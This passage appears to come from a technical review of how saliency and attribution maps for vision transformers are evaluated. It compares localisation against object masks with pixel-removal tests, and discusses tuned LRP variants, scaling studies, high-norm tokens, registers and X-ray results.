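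### One model, two winners

*Playing the network backward* gives the clearest case of localisation and removal disagreeing on a single vision transformer. The paper describes relevance propagation as a game in which two players pass relevance from the class score back towards the pixels. One choice of rules gives αβ-LRP exactly, and changing the rules gives new versions of it. The most important setting is a "temperature". Each neuron sends most of its relevance along its strongest connections when the temperature is low, and spreads it more evenly as the temperature rises.

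The researchers used photographs that came from 50 ImageNet classes and had exact masks. They tried 2,021 configurations across all the methods on 50 validation images, one per class. For each method, they picked the configuration with the best combined rank on three localisation scores and, separately, the one with the best combined rank on three removal scores. They then tested both on 565 other images.

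The table gives results for the configurations chosen by localisation and for the default form of αβ-LRP. The pixel-flipping score is the area under the curve for the first 20% of flips. Selectivity is another removal score, and lower is better for both.

| Method on ViT-B/16 | Share of relevance inside the mask | Pixel flipping | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-LRP, tuned | 0.711 | 7.48 | 5.11 |
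| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 4.58 |
| LRP with the γ-rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 4.45 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.615 | 7.60 | 4.91 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 7.50 | 5.14 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | 0.533 | 7.62 | 5.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 5.03 |
| αβ-LRP, default | 0.509 | 6.97 | 4.85 |
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 6.03 |

The tuned αβ-LRP puts the most relevance on the object, but AttnLRP does clearly better on both removal scores. Tuning αβ-LRP for removal instead improved its pixel-flipping score to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP. This result is more credible than most removal scores because it is unfavorable to the researchers' own method.

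The two αβ-LRP rows allow a better-controlled comparison because only the settings differ. Tuning raised the share of relevance inside the mask from 0.509 to 0.711 but made both removal scores worse. Around the tuned settings, raising only the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered the share inside the mask from 0.723 to 0.461, as the maps began to include surroundings that, according to the paper, the network had used.

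Masks still contain some information about faithfulness. Across the nine rows, the rankings by mask and by pixel flipping correlate at about 0.44, and the plain gradient ranks last in both.

Pixel flipping is also biased. It tends to favour scattered pixels, which may partly explain why the smooth maps from Transformer Attribution and Generic Attention Explainability scored poorly. But scatter alone isn't enough for a good score, or the gradient would do well. The tuned αβ-LRP, the best localiser, also did badly when the researchers randomised the weights, so it was weak on two tests that don't use masks. Its maps changed only slightly more than those of the default version, which kept the highest rank correlation of any method on this network.

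The researchers tuned for localisation for two sensible reasons. They designed the new settings to control how tightly relevance concentrates, and a localisation score is a natural way to show that the control works. They also wanted a reference from outside the model, and earlier work on LRP had compared its rules by the relevance inside object boxes. But neither reason makes the mask a measure of what the network used. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that a sharper map can leave out evidence outside the mask.

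Without further tuning, the same settings also gave the highest share inside the mask on VOC photographs, 0.459 compared with 0.413 for Transformer Attribution. This shows that the maps also locate objects in other photographs, but it doesn't show that they reflect the model's reasons better.

### Larger models and low scores

If larger networks learned to rely more on the object, their faithful maps should match masks better. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* tested 11 networks on photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays, using five attribution methods and two localisation scores. One score is relevance rank accuracy, and the other averages the share of positive attribution values inside the mask and the share of negative values outside it.

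Of 90 comparisons between network sizes, 42 showed a statistically significant difference. The largest network in a family did best in 11 of these, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the differences were small.

The vision transformers' maps scored low, although both ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16 classified the pet photographs almost perfectly. Excluding Grad-CAM, which the study computed at an unsuitable layer, relevance rank accuracy was 0.34 to 0.35 for ViT-B/16 and 0.32 to 0.33 for ViT-L/16. A random ranking would score about 0.30, because the animals fill 29.7% of the image on average. Both networks' maps score barely above that, which leaves little room for a larger network to show any advantage.

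The study treats overlap between the map and the animal's outline as a measure of explanation quality, so its evidence doesn't fully support its title. A larger network might use more of an animal's surroundings, or recognise it from a smaller part. Faithful maps would then match the full outline less well, even if the attribution methods worked as well as they do on a smaller network.

The results for X-rays of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) are harder to dismiss. ViT-B/16 had an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, meaning that it scored an affected patient's X-ray higher than an unaffected patient's 83% of the time. However, relevance rank accuracy was at most 0.026 for any method. The marked region covers 1.4% of the image, so chance would give about 0.014.

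The paper suggests that the networks may rely on something outside the marked region, which would be an important fault in a medical model. But an average mask covers only 709 pixels, fewer than three of the transformer's patches, so a slightly misplaced or blurred map would miss it. The maps could also be wrong. Dropping the patches over the marked region and running the network again would help distinguish these cases. If the network still predicted pneumothorax, it could make that prediction without the region.

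### Bright patches in an empty background

Attention maps often have isolated bright spots in empty parts of the image, such as plain sky. A localisation score treats these as errors. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced many of them to output tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths). In the largest DINOv2 network, most output tokens had a norm between 0 and 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, in patches that were very similar to their neighbours.

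Darcet and colleagues then tested what a single token contains. They trained linear models to predict the patch's position, its pixels or the class of the whole image from one token:

| Prediction from one token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
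| Species of bird (accuracy) | 18.6% | 84.9% |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |

The high-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch but contained far more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network finds patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store and process global information.

A vision transformer may store information from other patches in the token for a patch of sky. If the class token attends strongly to that token, a raw attention map will show a bright spot in the sky. The spot may correctly show where the class token got its information, but it doesn't show that the sky's pixels mattered. Attention rollout can attribute some of the importance to the patches that the information originally came from, but only as far as the attention weights reveal them.

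*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* shows experimentally that high-norm tokens can be moved to different image patches. In a ViT-B/16 trained on images with captions, fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently very active at the high-norm tokens. The researchers copied the highest activation of such neurons to tokens they chose and set the neurons' activations to zero at all other tokens. This let them move the bright spots anywhere in the image, even into the shape of a heart.

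The researchers also moved the neurons' activity out of the image and into an added token, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%. When they silenced the neurons instead, accuracy fell by about 20%. The network therefore depends on the content this activity stores, but the content doesn't have to be in a background patch such as sky.

Registers, the extra tokens Darcet and colleagues proposed, give a network a dedicated place for this storage. Adding them to DINOv2 raised its ImageNet accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.8%, but a method that finds objects from the network's features improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on VOC photographs. Registers have no position in the image, so a heat map leaves out the attention they receive. The map may therefore look cleaner partly because it no longer shows some of the tokens that the class token takes information from.

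Not every bright spot has this explanation. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that high-norm tokens in the largest DINOv2 model tend to occur at patches with little information. In the next-largest model, they found bright spots in the attention map at tokens with ordinary norms. They also found high-norm tokens in some small networks, whereas Darcet and colleagues had found them only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2. A researcher should therefore check the norms, and ideally what the tokens contain, before treating a bright spot as storage.

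In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) found evidence against the storage account. They trained sparse autoencoders, which split a token's vector into a small number of active features, on layer 8 of DINOv2-small. The features of high-norm tokens mostly matched background and texture. Removing the five most active features changed the network's representation of the image by only 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for register features.

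This is weak evidence about larger networks. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms, a group that exists in any network, even one without true outliers. Darcet and colleagues found no outliers in DINOv2-small. Removing the five least active register features caused almost as large a change, 47.05%, so the size of the effect doesn't depend much on what the features represent.

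### When a mask is a fair reference

Defenders of localisation tests can argue that an object mask is a fair reference when the object is known to cause the prediction. FunnyBirds and CLEVR-XAI come close to meeting this condition because their backgrounds are useless for the prediction. In real photographs, the object may not be the cause, but a low score can still indicate that a method is broken if other methods score well on the same network.

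For example, on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that takes less compute, Grad-CAM put only 0.27 of its scores inside the masks, while VarGrad put 0.57. Both explained the same predictions, so the network's choice of cues can't account for the gap. Grad-CAM is probably at fault, since Nishankar and colleagues measured unusually flat final features in the smaller EfficientViT-B1, which would give Grad-CAM little variation to map.

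The defenders can also argue that removal tests are flawed, because their results depend on what replaces the removed pixels and they may reward scattered pixels. Nishankar and colleagues found that their pointing game could separate the methods but their faithfulness correlation could not. They recommend relying less on such correlations and more on localisation against known objects, causal benchmarks or approximations of Shapley values.

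This is a good argument against that faithfulness score as they configured it, but a weaker one for localisation. A score based only on how close a map's peak is to the image's centre might also rank the methods consistently without measuring faithfulness.

When an object fills most of a photograph, the network is likely to use it, but a random map will also land on it. Choosing smaller objects makes chance hits rare, but the network may then depend more on the surroundings, as it does for ping-pong balls.

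A practical compromise is to check the images before scoring any maps. On a vision transformer, a researcher can drop all the tokens outside the object mask and see whether the prediction stays the same, then drop only those inside and see whether it changes. Images that pass both checks are reasonable to use in a localisation test. Removing tokens can introduce some bias into the checks, but every map is then scored on the same images, and no map determines which patches the researcher removes.
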